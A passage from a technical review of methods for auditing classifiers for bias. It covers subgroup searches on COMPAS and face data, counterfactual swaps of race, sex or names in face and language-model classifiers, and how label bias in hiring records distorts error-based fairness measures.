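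1. Divide each characteristic into categories, such as "under 25" or "more than three prior offences".
2. List every combination of categories that covers at least a minimum share of the records.
3. Calculate an error rate for each combination and subtract the rate for the whole dataset. The result is the combination's divergence.
4. Rank the combinations by divergence, and use a t-test to check whether chance could explain it.
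5. Divide the divergence among the characteristics using Shapley values, a method from game theory. Each characteristic's share is the average change when it joins the rule, over all the orders in which the characteristics could be added.

They applied this to COMPAS risk scores, with a minimum size of about 100 defendants. These are the subgroups with the highest rates of each kind of error:

| Defendants | False positive rate | False negative rate |
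|---|---|---|
| All | 9% | 70% |
| Men under 25 with more than three prior offences | 68% | 36% |
| White defendants over 45 charged with a misdemeanour | 1% | 100% |

The two searches, one for each kind of error, find opposite kinds of people, and each subgroup has fewer errors of the other kind than average. An auditor who searches by error therefore has to decide first which kind of error matters.

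Sex contributes little to the first result. Removing it from the rule lowers the divergence from 59 points to 53, and age and prior offences account for most of the divergence in about equal parts. Race isn't essential to the second result either, since replacing "White" with "no prior offences" also gives a false negative rate of 100%. These contributions describe how the error rate changes as the rule covers different people, not how it would change if the same people had a different race or sex.

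*FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) handles characteristics such as age without dividing them into categories, and separates performance differences into bias and variance. *Auditing Predictive Models for Intersectional Biases* (2023) presents a method to search for subgroups of a protected class that are adversely affected under any of several fairness definitions.

Aslam, Alsayed and colleagues (2026), in *CIFA*, audited classifiers that predict gender from face photographs. They combined demographic attributes such as race and age with image features such as lighting, quality and glasses, and ranked all combinations with enough images by accuracy. On the UTKFace dataset, one standard model was 92.3% accurate overall and 86.6% accurate in bright lighting, the worst single image condition. In the worst combination, it was 65.9% accurate, a gap of 26.4 points below its overall accuracy. The gap was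 about 21 points on a second dataset and 7.5 on a third.

Giving rare combinations more weight in training raised the lowest UTKFace accuracy to 74.2%. Training the model to do well on its worst group reduced the gap to 16.7 points but lowered overall accuracy to 89.4%. None of the methods was best across all datasets and models.

The worst combination may contain as few as 44 images, the smallest number that can give an accuracy of 65.91% (29 correct). In a group that size, accuracy typically varies by about 7 points by chance, and the worst of many small groups will usually look worse than it is.

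### Searching by a feature's influence

Chang, Fishman and Neel (2024), in *Feature Importance Disparities for Data Bias Investigations*, search for subgroups in which one input has an unusually large or small influence on a model. They motivate this with an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork. Suppose bright students in the majority tend to study finance, while bright students in a minority tend to study mathematics. The subject is informative for both groups, but a classifier that selects finance students will find most of the bright students and miss those in the minority.

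For each input, the method calculates

disparity = |average importance in the subgroup − average importance in the whole dataset|,

and looks for the subgroup and input with the largest disparity. The result depends on how one measures importance. Chang and colleagues use three methods that give every input a value for each person:

- LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's output for similar cases and uses its coefficients.
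- SHAP divides each prediction among the inputs using Shapley values.
- Saliency measures how much the output changes when an input changes very slightly.

A fourth method compares the coefficients of a linear regression fitted to the subgroup with those of one fitted to everyone.

The four datasets contain 395 Portuguese school pupils, 6,172 COMPAS defendants, 30,488 people whom a bank contacted about opening an account, and 50,008 Michigan census records that include income. The researchers searched for subgroups containing 1% to 25% of the data and measured the disparities on records not used in the search.

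They then compared influence with error in both directions, first by checking common fairness measures on the subgroups with the largest disparities. The table shows how these subgroups differ from the whole dataset, in percentage points. Calibration error is the typical difference between predicted probabilities and actual rates.

| Data and method | Input | Subgroup mainly defined by | Positive predictions | True positive rate | False positive rate | Calibration error |
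|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, LIME | Age | Native American | −16 | −20 | −7 | +24 |
| COMPAS, SHAP | Age | Asian American | +37 | +26 | +40 | −12 |
| COMPAS, saliency | Arrests without charge | Native American | −24 | −35 | −12 | +37 |
| Bank, LIME | Number of employees | Marital status | +11 | +8 | +7 | −15 |
| Bank, SHAP | Interest rate | Marital status | +11 | +8 | +7 | −17 |
| Income, LIME | Age | Marital status | −15 | −9 | −7 | +19 |
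| Income, SHAP | Education | Asian American | +17 | +20 | +5 | −9 |

All seven subgroups differ noticeably from the average, but four of them are better calibrated than average. The first three measures rise or fall together in every row, so each subgroup has more errors of one kind and fewer of the other. A different mix of risks would produce the same pattern. These rates alone don't show whether a subgroup's error level is higher than average, because that also depends on its base rate.

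For the opposite direction, Chang and colleagues used Kearns and colleagues' program to find the subgroups with the worst false positive scores, then looked for the input with the largest disparity in each subgroup.

| Data and method | Largest disparity found by searching for influence | Largest disparity in the subgroup with the worst false positives | Second as a share of the first |
|---|---|---|---|
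| COMPAS, LIME | 0.14 (age) | 0.04 (age) | 29% |
| COMPAS, SHAP | 0.40 (age) | 0.06 (age) | 15% |
| COMPAS, saliency | 0.09 (arrests without charge) | 0.03 (sex) | 33% |
| Bank, LIME | 0.03 (number of employees) | 0.008 (number of employees) | 27% |
| Bank, SHAP | 0.016 (interest rate) | 0.004 (employment variation) | 25% |
| Income, LIME | 0.11 (age) | 0.05 (age) | 45% |
| Income, SHAP | 0.13 (education) | 0.05 (age) | 38% |

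The researchers conclude that the worst violators also have high disparities, though smaller than those found by the influence search. But if both searches had found the same subgroups, the disparities would be equal. Those in the error search's subgroups are less than half as large, and the input is the same in only four of the seven rows. Part of the difference may come from the false positive score, which favours large subgroups. For example, if base rates are equal, a 10-point gap outranks a 40-point gap in a subgroup one-fifth the size.

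In a separate COMPAS example, Chang and colleagues used SHAP and found that the number of prior offences was much more important for a subgroup of mostly Native American and African-American men, about 9% of the training data. Accuracy for this subgroup was only about 1% lower than overall, and the false positive rate about 1% higher, so an auditor who ranked subgroups by error would have had little reason to investigate it. Yet training a separate model for the subgroup raised accuracy by 7% and lowered the false positive rate by 7.5%. If those gains hold for new defendants, the original model was making avoidable mistakes in a subgroup whose error rate looked ordinary.

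Chang and colleagues warn that a large disparity in importance does not guarantee a disparity in fairness, because it may only reflect a correlation between the input and the sensitive attributes that define the subgroup. They also note that importance methods can be unstable and often disagree. In the COMPAS data, LIME leads to a subgroup with unusually few positive predictions, while SHAP leads to one with unusually many.

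Their results are even weaker evidence about the effect of a sensitive attribute. Feature importance describes how a model uses an input, not a causal effect, and the input is often something other than the sensitive attribute. Prior offences may matter more to the model's predictions for one subgroup because police have treated its members differently, because the offences predict reoffending better there, or because the model has learned a chance pattern. The subgroups are also defined by sensitive attributes, so they may contain few or no people of another race for comparison. For example, an auditor can't estimate the effect of being Native American from a subgroup that contains only Native Americans.

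### Searching for differences in outcome

Xu and Vreeken (2026), in *Differential Subgroup Discovery*, come closer to the question. Their method, DiffSub, looks for people who share certain characteristics but whose outcomes differ strongly between two groups, such as women and men. These are subgroups in the sense used for the loan and hiring examples, with members of both groups in each. DiffSub searches for the rule that maximizes

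G^γ × E − λ × C.

- G, generality, measures the subgroup's size. It is the square root of the share of one group that belongs to the subgroup times the share of the other that does.
- E, exceptionality, measures how much the two groups' outcomes differ within the subgroup. It is zero if they have the same distribution.
- C, covariate dependence, measures how much the outcome still depends on other recorded characteristics within the subgroup, for members of the same group.

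The auditor chooses γ, which sets how much size matters, and λ, which sets the penalty for C. DiffSub starts with a rule that has soft boundaries, such as an approximate age range, adjusts it step by step to improve the score, and gradually sharpens the boundaries.

Xu and Vreeken work out what such a difference in outcomes means under four causal structures:

| Structure | What the difference within the subgroup means |
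|---|---|
| Other characteristics affect both membership and the outcome | It is the effect of membership if the data include every confounder and C is zero. |
| Membership is random, as in a drug trial | It is the effect of membership whatever the value of C. |
| Membership affects other characteristics as well as the outcome, as race or sex may | It is the direct effect, with those characteristics held fixed, if C is zero. |
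| Membership affects the outcome only through other characteristics | No subgroup can combine a difference with a C of zero, so finding one is evidence of a direct effect. |

In real data, the penalty reduces C, but not necessarily to zero. The third case also requires that no unrecorded factor explains the difference.

In the loan records, DiffSub's result would depend on the penalty. Without a penalty, it would pick all applicants together, because their repayment rates differ by 10 points between the races, although only 2 of those points are a direct effect. With a heavy penalty, it would choose among the four original subgroups, within which neither age nor job status varies. The direct effect is 2 points in each, but the divergence that Xu and Vreeken use for E is nearly three times as large between 91% and 89% as between 51% and 49%. DiffSub would therefore pick the applicants aged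 40 or over with steady jobs, for whom the classifier's error is lowest.

The two searches can also find different subgroups when effects are larger. If C is zero, no other recorded characteristic helps to predict the outcome within a group, so the earlier limits on error apply. Whether an error search would find a subgroup with a very large effect therefore depends on whether the classifier uses the sensitive attribute or can infer it from other inputs.

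Xu and Vreeken first tested DiffSub on simulated data in which they planted a subgroup with a larger effect. DiffSub recovered the subgroup more accurately than the competing methods, whether membership was random, depended on other characteristics or affected them. On a standard benchmark with simulated treatment effects, its typical error in estimating effects was 1.73, compared with 2.17 for a causal forest. Without the penalty for C, DiffSub's error was 3.77. A less interpretable method had a lower error than any of these, at 1.19.

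The researchers compared DiffSub with a conventional search for unusual death rates, using records of COVID-19 patients from two New York hospitals. The conventional search found patients under 74 without coronary artery or cerebrovascular disease. These patients died less often than others, but the death rates for men and women were similar. DiffSub found non-Black patients who had diabetes but neither cerebrovascular disease nor high blood pressure. In this group, men died much more often than women, although the overall death rate was not especially high. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (Bi, Pinkerton and colleagues, 2026) notes more generally that people at high risk of an outcome do not necessarily respond differently to a treatment.

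DiffSub can also search for differences in error. Xu and Vreeken used it on the Adult data to compare the mistakes of two classifiers instead of the outcomes of two groups of people, and this comparison involved no sensitive attribute. Among people without a doctorate who had capital gains between about $2,600 and $95,700, logistic regression was wrong 20% of the time, while a more flexible model was wrong only 3% of the time.

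*Causal Explanations for Disparate Trends* (2025) describes another method, which uses an assumed causal diagram to search for several subpopulations in which some factor has a strong effect that could explain a disparity between two groups. Neither method searches for subgroups with both high error and a large effect of the sensitive attribute.

### The missing comparison

Of these, only the comparison by Chang and colleagues runs in both directions, and it concerns the importance of inputs. It suggests that subgroups with unusual influence often also have unusual error rates, but that the two searches usually find different subgroups. The COVID-19 result shows that a search for extreme outcomes can miss a large difference between groups, but it doesn't involve a classifier's errors.

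A direct test would use one dataset, one classifier and one list of possible subgroups defined by characteristics other than the sensitive attribute. Researchers would rank the subgroups by error and again by the estimated effect of the attribute, then measure how many people the top subgroups in the two rankings share. They would need to search for subgroups in one set of records and check them in another. They would also have to compare subgroups with similar base rates, because outcomes near 50–50 can produce both high error and large effects.

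An auditor could make much of this comparison by running DiffSub three times on the same women and men, using the recorded outcome, the classifier's prediction and whether the classifier was wrong. The results would show whether the largest differences between women and men in outcomes, predictions and errors occur among the same people. The auditor would still need to rank subgroups by error rate separately, because a subgroup's error rate can be high but equal for women and men.

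## Experiments that change the sensitive attribute in the classifier's input

Recorded data rarely contain two people who differ only in a sensitive attribute, but an experimenter who can run the classifier doesn't need such a pair. They can change the attribute in the input, leave the rest alone, and see whether the prediction changes. This measures the attribute's effect on the prediction without any assumptions about how people's circumstances came about. If the experimenter also knows the correct answer, and the change doesn't alter it, the same test measures the effect on error. An experiment of this kind on face classifiers contradicted the obvious interpretation of a well-known set of error rates.

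### Errors on darker-skinned women

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that classify a face as female or male. Existing test collections consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so the researchers gathered official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned each person one of six skin types, which the researchers merged into "lighter" and "darker". These are the shares that each program misclassified:

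| Program | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21% of the people in the portraits and accounted for 61% to 72% of the mistakes.

Poorer photographs from the African parliaments could have caused some of this. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits were sharp and consistent and the range of skin types was widest. The programs misclassified 24% to 36% of the darker-skinned women there and none of the lighter-skinned women, though there were only about 27 lighter-skinned women.

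The researchers suggested that darker skin might be associated with facial shapes or ways of presenting gender that were uncommon in the programs' training data. They did not conclude that skin colour itself caused the errors.

### Changing one feature of a face at a time

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, separated skin tone from some of these other features by using synthetic faces. They worked with StyleGAN2, a program that turns a list of random numbers into a realistic picture of a face. Gradual changes in the numbers produce gradual changes in the face, so it is possible to find a direction that alters hair length, say, and not much else. They proceeded as follows:

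1. They generated 5,000 random faces and paid people to rate each one for gender, skin tone, hair length, age, facial hair, makeup, smiling and realism.
2. They fitted a linear model for each feature that predicts its rating from the numbers behind the picture. The model gives the direction in which that feature changes fastest.
3. They adjusted each direction so that moving along it left the other models' predictions unchanged. Without this step, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine.
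4. They made eight versions of each of 1,000 starting faces, one for every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and female or male appearance.
5. They had people rate all 8,000 pictures. No real person stands behind a synthetic face, so the gender that raters perceived served as the correct answer.
6. They discarded pictures that looked fake or ambiguous, and then those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335.

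Five people rated each picture on each feature, for a total of about 520,000 ratings.

Balakrishnan and colleagues trained two gender classifiers with ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network. They trained one on the CelebA celebrity photographs and the other on FairFace, a collection that its makers designed to be more balanced. On a copy of the parliamentary portraits, both made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, as the commercial programs had. On the synthetic faces, both were again wrong more often about women than about men, and more often about short-haired women than about long-haired women. Changing the skin tone made no consistent difference. For example, both classifiers did about as well on long-haired women with darker skin as on those with lighter skin.

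To separate the features further, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to the mistakes of each classifier:

log-odds of a mistake = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + β₁₇x₁₇.

Each x is 1 if the face has a certain feature, such as a beard, and 0 if it doesn't. The coefficient β is the change in the log-odds of a mistake when the feature is present and the others stay the same. It measures the feature's effect on error if the equation fits, no relevant feature is missing, and none of the other features is a consequence of this one. Facial hair, gender, makeup, hair length and age had clear effects, but the effect of skin tone was negligible.

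Skin tone also has no effect on the outcome in this experiment, because changing it isn't meant to alter the gender that people see. Error on the portraits was therefore highest for a group defined partly by skin tone, even though skin tone affected neither the outcome nor the chance of a mistake.

### How hair length can look like skin tone

In the parliamentary portraits, hardly any lighter-skinned women had short hair, so hair length and skin tone were correlated. An invented example shows how this could produce the error rates. Suppose a classifier is wrong about 30% of short-haired women and 5% of long-haired women, whatever their skin tone. If 80% of the darker-skinned women and 10% of the lighter-skinned women have short hair, the error rates are

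Darker-skinned women: 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%

Lighter-skinned women: 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%.

Correcting for this by comparing women with the same hair length would be unreliable, because the portraits include so few short-haired, lighter-skinned women that positivity nearly fails. The synthetic faces solve this problem because the experimenter can make as many of each kind as needed.

The explanation affects how developers should fix the classifier. Going by the error rates, they might add photographs of darker-skinned women to the training data. Balakrishnan and colleagues conclude from their experiment that developers should add photographs of short-haired women and long-haired men of all races, along with children and teenagers.

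### What the face experiment leaves open

Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test the commercial programs, partly because a company can change its program, and nobody could then repeat the experiment. Their own classifiers made similar errors on the portraits, but the causes may have been different, so skin tone could still have affected the Microsoft, IBM or Face++ programs.

StyleGAN2 was also trained mostly on faces that look White, and it tends to generate similar ones. Darkening the skin of such a face may leave its shape mostly unchanged. If so, the experiment rarely included the facial shapes that Buolamwini and Gebru had in mind, and it tested only the effect of skin colour.

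Some edits had side effects. Lengthening a man's hair often also gave him a beard, which may be why long hair didn't increase the errors on men. Turning a darker-skinned man into a woman often added earrings, and nobody had rated the pictures for earrings. A classifier that associates earrings with women would do better on these faces than on real darker-skinned women, so the earrings could have hidden an effect of skin tone.

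Even if the experiment is sound, one can reply that the programs did misclassify more of the darker-skinned women. Hair length may itself depend on race, through hair texture or custom. It would then be a mediator, and the extra mistakes would be an indirect effect of race that an experiment on skin tone leaves out by design. Balakrishnan and colleagues accept that error rates from real photographs are informative about unequal impact on the people in them. They object to applying the rates to other populations, since middle-aged politicians from Scandinavia and Africa do not resemble the White and Black populations of the United States.

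### Changing apparent race as a whole

A later experiment by two of the same researchers did find an effect. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023), in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*, tested programs that decide whether two pictures show the same person. They made six versions of each of 100 starting faces, covering women and men who looked White, Black or East Asian. They then varied the pose, lighting, age and expression of every version in the same way, and combined the resulting 10,200 pictures into 48,000 pairs. Nine people judged whether each pair showed the same person, and their consensus served as the correct answer. All three research models they tested were more accurate on White faces than on Black or East Asian faces.

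The human judgements did not differ significantly between the groups, which counts against the possible explanation that the image generator made Black and East Asian faces that were harder to tell apart. One weakness is that the researchers used labels from an existing face classifier to find the directions for race and gender. Balakrishnan and colleagues had avoided this shortcut in the earlier experiment because that classifier's own biases could affect the edits.

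The two experiments are compatible because recognizing a person is a different task from classifying gender, and because an edit that changes apparent race can alter the shape of the face as well as its colour. To the extent that the edits changed only the intended attribute, that attribute caused the higher error rates of some groups in face recognition, but apparently not in gender classification. Neither result can safely be assumed to hold for other tasks.

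### Swapping an entry and counting changed decisions

In tabular data, a sensitive attribute can be changed by editing one entry. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) describes two such tests. In the first, Barach trained a logistic regression on the Adult income data to stand in for hiring software, treating an income above $50,000 as a decision to advance the applicant. The inputs included sex, race and whether the person was 40 or over. Barach set these three to the same baseline values for everyone, left education, working hours and type of employer unchanged, and ran the classifier again. The second test used the COMPAS data and changed only race.

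| | Adult | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions tested | 14,653 | 1,584 |
| Decisions that changed | 8.0% | 2.7% |
| Unfavourable decisions that became favourable | 0.90% | 2.65% |
| AUC for group membership | 0.672 | 0.707 |
| AUC for the size of the change in score | 0.963 | 1.000 |

The AUC here is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen changed decision above a randomly chosen unchanged one, so guessing would give 0.5.

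In COMPAS, nearly all the changes favoured Black defendants. In Adult, the outcome changed for 8.0% of people, but only about one change in nine helped the person. The rest, 7.1% of people, had advanced but would have been rejected at the baseline. Barach counts people aged 40 or over as disadvantaged, but older people in these data tend to earn more, so most of the 7.1% probably lost the benefit of their age. The 8.0% figure is therefore a poor measure of how many people the classifier harmed.

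Group membership was a weak predictor of which decisions would change. In COMPAS, all the decisions that changed were for Black defendants, but only about 4% of Black defendants were affected. Closeness to the cut-off was a much better predictor, with an AUC of 0.883 in the Adult data.

That last figure fits the earlier argument that, when effects are small and the cut-off is 50%, the people whose predictions depend on the attribute have scores near 50%, where mistakes are also common. However, Barach did not compare the changed decisions with the classifier's mistakes, and many decisions near the cut-off would not change under any swap of the attribute.

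As in the loan example, swapping the sensitive attribute may leave the error rate almost unchanged, because near a 50% cut-off the swap corrects about as many mistakes as it creates. An auditor who compared only total errors before and after the swap could therefore miss a large effect on individual decisions.

### Why the COMPAS detection score had to be perfect

Barach's AUC of 1.000 is not evidence that the method detects bias well. Computing the size of the change requires scoring each person twice, once with the recorded race and once with the baseline. Anyone who has both scores can already list the decisions that changed.

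With a logistic regression, a single attribute and a cut-off of 50%, a perfect ranking follows from the algebra. Suppose that changing a defendant's race from Black to White adds b to the log-odds of a favourable prediction. For a Black defendant whose log-odds were l, the score changes by

σ(l + b) − σ(l),

where σ converts log-odds into a probability. A probability of 50% corresponds to log-odds of zero, so the decision changes if l is between −b and 0. The change in the score is largest exactly halfway, at l = −b/2, and falls away equally on both sides. Every decision that changes therefore has a larger change in score than every decision that doesn't, whatever the data. White defendants are already at the baseline, and their scores don't move. In Adult, three attributes change at once and the log-odds move by different amounts for different people, so the ranking is no longer perfect,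 but it is just as circular.

The same problem affects the claim that the method saves reviewers' time. Barach reports that the 5% of decisions with the largest changes in score include 55% of the decisions in which someone was denied a favourable result because of the attributes, compared with 6% for a review by group membership. But the swap already identifies all of these decisions, so reviewers could read only those, which make up 0.9% of the total.

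Barach also tried replacing every changed decision with the baseline decision. The COMPAS figures imply that this would raise the share of favourable predictions for Black defendants from about 49% to 54%, against 77% for White defendants, so most of the gap doesn't come from the classifier's direct use of race. In Adult, women's rate of advancing would rise from 8% to 45% of men's rate, still short of the 80% that US regulators use as a rule of thumb. The overall share of people who advance would fall from 12.8% to about 6.6%, so much of that improvement would come from rejecting more people.

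### Changing the name on an application

The text a language model reads may not state a person's race or sex, so *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) changed the person's name, a technique borrowed from experiments on human employers. The researchers invented profiles and made six copies of each, identical except for a name typical of White, Black or Hispanic women or men. Four language models then made 7,909 decisions about whether to advance a job applicant, approve a loan or treat a patient as more urgent, and gave each case a score. The models were Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Fable, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. Some prompts asked for an immediate decision, while others asked the model to reason first, imagine a panel discussion or consider requesting more information.

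Unlike a logistic regression, a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. A decision that changes when the name changes might have changed anyway, so Morla and colleagues repeated identical prompts to measure this noise.

The comparison with noise is easy to get wrong. The gap between the highest and lowest of six scores is usually larger than the gap between two scores, even if all of them vary at random around the same average. For normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, the average gap is

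2.53σ among six scores, and 1.13σ between two.

The ratio between them is 2.25, so six names will appear to produce more than twice as much variation as noise does, even when names have no effect. In an earlier draft, Morla and colleagues found a ratio of about 2.4 and took it for a substantial disparity. Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. If a model approves the same application 10% of the time, two identical requests get different answers 18% of the time, but six get a mix of answers 47% of the time.

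With the correct comparison, most of the apparent disparity disappeared. The researchers examined 34 combinations of model, task and prompt. In the 23 where they could measure the noise reliably, the median spread between names was 0.88 times what noise alone would produce. The spread clearly exceeded the noise in two combinations, both involving Llama, but no group of names scored consistently higher or lower in those two.

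A separate test for a consistent order among the groups detected an effect in four combinations, all in hiring. Names typical of White men had the lowest average score in all four, 1.4 to 2.7 points below the highest group on a 100-point scale. In one combination, Sonnet advanced 50% of applications with White men's names and 65% of those with Black women's names. These results come from only 24 hiring profiles, and the lending and medical tests used 12 each. The researchers estimate that the hiring tests would almost always detect a large effect but would miss a moderate one about a third of the time.

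Besides race and sex, a name can also suggest immigration status and social class. When Morla and colleagues asked two language models about the names alone, the models classified the Hispanic names as belonging to people born abroad in 70% and 100% of cases, compared with at most 10% for the other names. Any effect of a Hispanic name could therefore be an effect of apparent immigration status.

The applicants were invented, so there are no job outcomes to check the decisions against, and this test can't show whether names matter most where models make mistakes. The researchers had labelled the profiles in advance as clear acceptances, borderline cases or clear rejections. For jobs, Haiku advanced 99.3% of the clear acceptances, 50.7% of the borderline applicants and 0.2% of the clear rejections, so a name could hardly change its decision on anyone except the borderline applicants.

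### What a swap misses

A swap compares two predictions for the same person:

Ŷ(x, S=1) − Ŷ(x, S=0),

where x stands for all the other inputs. An attribute-blind classifier doesn't use S, so both terms are the same calculation and the difference is zero. Every attribute-blind classifier passes the test, including one that reproduces past discrimination through its other inputs.

In the loan example, being non-White doubles the rate at which the attribute-blind lender rejects applicants under 40, from 20% to 40%, because race affects who has a steady job. A swap that changes race but not job status in the input would show no effect.

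An input can also be a proxy for the attribute without being a consequence of discrimination. In the earlier hiring example, a classifier that used a hobby in place of sex would reject 90% of the women and 10% of the men. Changing only the entry for sex would not change any decision, but changing the hobby as well would flip every one. The result of a swap therefore depends on which inputs the auditor changes, a limitation that Barach acknowledges.

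A close proxy causes a different problem when the classifier does use the attribute. Suppose race and postcode match perfectly in the training data. A classifier can then rely on either one or both and make the same decisions about every real applicant. Changing only race could therefore have a large effect or none, depending on how training happened to divide the weight between the two. The edited applicants also have combinations of race and postcode that were absent from the training data, so the classifier's decisions about them may mean little.

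### Comparing real people instead

Popoola and Sheppard (2025), in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?*, avoid such unrealistic applicants by pairing each person with a real person from the other group who has the same recorded outcome and the most similar finances. They then check whether the classifier gives both people the same decision and whether it does so for the same reasons.

To describe the reasons, they use integrated gradients, a technique that moves gradually from an average applicant to the actual one and adds up how much each input changes the score along the way. This gives every applicant a list of contributions, such as so much for income and so much for existing debts. Popoola and Sheppard treat each list as an arrow, scale it to length 1, and calculate

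disagreement = ½ × distance between the two arrows.

The result is 0 if the inputs contribute in the same proportions for both people and 1 if the arrows point in opposite directions.

They applied this to German credit records, the Adult data, 2024 mortgage records and a synthetic dataset. The table shows the share of people who received the same decision as their partner but for different reasons.

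| Data | Ordinary classifier | Cut-offs adjusted to equalize error rates | Training with a limit on the error gap | Training for consistent reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 67.9% | 91.6% | 89.9% | 17.1% |
| Adult | 67.8% | 92.1% | 93.4% | 1.0% |
| Mortgages | 50.7% | 49.7% | 50.8% | 1.0% |
| Synthetic | 38.9% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 30.0% |

Popoola and Sheppard conclude that methods for equalizing error rates can make a classifier's decisions agree while it still applies different standards to the groups. Neither error rates nor a count of changed decisions would reveal this difference.

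Their measure can also report different reasons for two people when the classifier applies the same rule to both. Suppose a classifier uses only income, with the same weight for everyone, and the average applicant earns $50,000. Income slightly raises the score of someone who earns $51,000 and slightly lowers the score of a partner who earns $49,000. After scaling, the two arrows point in opposite directions, so the disagreement is 1, the highest possible value. This problem seems to have affected the results on the synthetic data. The method reported different reasons for 39% of people there, even though the correct answers depended only on financial inputs unrelated to group membership and the ordinary classifier was highly accurate. Pairing people within the same group would show how much disagreement comes from ordinary differences between individuals.

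Because partners must share a recorded outcome, the comparison also misses unfairness in the outcomes themselves. If a lender unfairly rejected a non-White applicant, the method pairs that applicant with a White applicant whom the lender also rejected.

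## When the recorded outcomes are themselves biased: hiring and health care

Ordinary error rates have the same problem, because a prediction counts as correct when it matches the recorded outcome. If an employer rejected applicants because of discrimination, a classifier that rejects the same applicants is counted as correct. When discrimination or faulty measurement distorts the recorded outcomes, researchers call it label bias.

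Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply to a firm, and half of each group is qualified. The firm hires all 50 qualified men but only 20 of the 50 qualified women. One classifier copies the firm's decisions exactly, and another accepts everyone who is qualified.

| | Copies the firm | Accepts all qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Error, judged by the firm's decisions | 0% | 15% |
| Error, judged by qualifications | 15% | 0% |
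| False positive rate for women, judged by the firm's decisions | 0% | 38% |
| False positive rate for men, judged by the firm's decisions | 0% | 0% |

Measured against the firm's decisions, the fair classifier is less accurate and seems to favour women. Its only apparent errors are on the 30 women the firm discriminated against. An auditor who looks for errors will therefore find these women if the classifier is fairer than the firm, but not if it reproduces the firm's decisions. Strong discrimination can even make decisions easier to predict, which follows from the limit given earlier on an attribute-aware classifier's error.

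Zhang, Ying and Miao (2026), in *Identifying the desert decision rule to assess and achieve fairness*, measured this conflict in a simulation, where they could know both the recorded decision and the one each person deserved. The simulated bias was strong. It overturned roughly four in ten favourable decisions that members of the disadvantaged group deserved, and gave a similar share of undeserving people in the advantaged group a favourable one. These are the results with 4,000 training records, where an AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing:

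| Method | AUC for the recorded decision | AUC for the deserved decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attribute-aware classifier | 0.772 | 0.603 |
| Attribute-blind classifier | 0.628 | 0.766 |
| Training with the attribute's average causal effect held at zero | 0.628 | 0.735 |
| Reweighting the training data to offset label bias | 0.676 | 0.795 |
| Estimating the deserved decision directly | 0.606 | 0.820 |

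In the simulation, the predictor that was most accurate on the recorded decisions was the least accurate on the deserved ones. The deserved decisions are unknown in real data, but a randomized experiment can show how much the recorded decisions depend on a sensitive attribute.

### Forty thousand fictitious applicants

For *Is It Harder for Older Workers to Find Jobs?* (2019), Neumark, Burn and Button sent employers 40,208 fictitious résumés for 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The jobs were in retail sales, administration, cleaning and security, and the applicants were about 30, 50 or 65 years old. The researchers chose names and graduation years at random to signal each applicant's sex and age, as UC Irvine's *Age discrimination in the job market may hurt women more* (2015) explains. The recorded outcome was whether the employer called back.

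In *The Illusion of Fairness*, Sariola, Button and colleagues (2026) used these records to test classifiers that imitate employers. They merged the two older age groups and found callback rates of about 19% for younger applicants and 14% for older ones. Because age was randomly assigned, the difference of nearly 5 percentage points estimates the average effect of age on the outcome without adjustment for confounders.

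They trained random forests and neural networks on the callbacks, with age among the inputs. Each classifier selected the 16% of applicants with the highest scores, to match the overall callback rate. The measure of fairness was

gap = false positive rate for younger applicants − false positive rate for older applicants.

A positive gap means that the classifier selects younger applicants labelled "no callback" more often than older applicants with the same label. Sariola and colleagues treat this as discrimination against older people.

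### Repairing the labels

To decide which callbacks depended on age, the researchers estimated an age effect for each applicant:

age effect = estimated chance of a callback if younger − estimated chance if older.

They used a method called virtual twins. A random forest is trained to predict callbacks from the résumés and then scores each applicant twice, once with each age. If the forest gives someone a 24% chance of a callback as a younger applicant and a 15% chance as an older one, the estimated effect of age is 9 percentage points. The earlier experiments made the same kind of swap, but here it is applied to a model of the employers' decisions to estimate the effect of age on callbacks.

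The repair then changes the labels as follows:

1. Among younger applicants with a callback, find the one with the largest age effect and change the label to "no callback".
2. Choose an older applicant without a callback and change the label to "callback".
3. Repeat until the callback rates of the two age groups are equal.

Sariola and colleagues use a small invented example to show how this affects the false positive gap. The repair changes 20 labels in each group, 15 of them for people the classifier had selected, and leaves the classifier's selections unchanged.

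| Labels | Group | Applicants labelled "no callback" | Selected by the classifier | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Younger | 100 | 30 | 30% |
| Original | Older | 100 | 20 | 20% |
| Repaired | Younger | 120 | 45 | 37.5% |
| Repaired | Older | 80 | 5 | 6.25% |

The gap rises from 10 to 31 points. Some younger applicants move from correct selections to false positives, and some older applicants move the other way.

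### A gap that changes direction

A common way to make a classifier fairer is to equalize the groups' rates of positive outcomes in the training data. Sariola and colleagues did this by randomly deleting older applicants who got no callback. They then tested the classifiers on both the original labels and repaired ones.

In one variation, they removed older applicants who had received callbacks until the difference in callback rates doubled to 10 percentage points. In another, they sampled the résumés so that 90% of younger applicants but 10% of older ones spoke Spanish, a skill that employers valued. This imitated the selection bias of ordinary hiring records. The gaps below are in percentage points.

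| Data | Classifier | Gap on original labels | Gap on repaired labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| As collected | Random forest | −3.1 | +4.2 |
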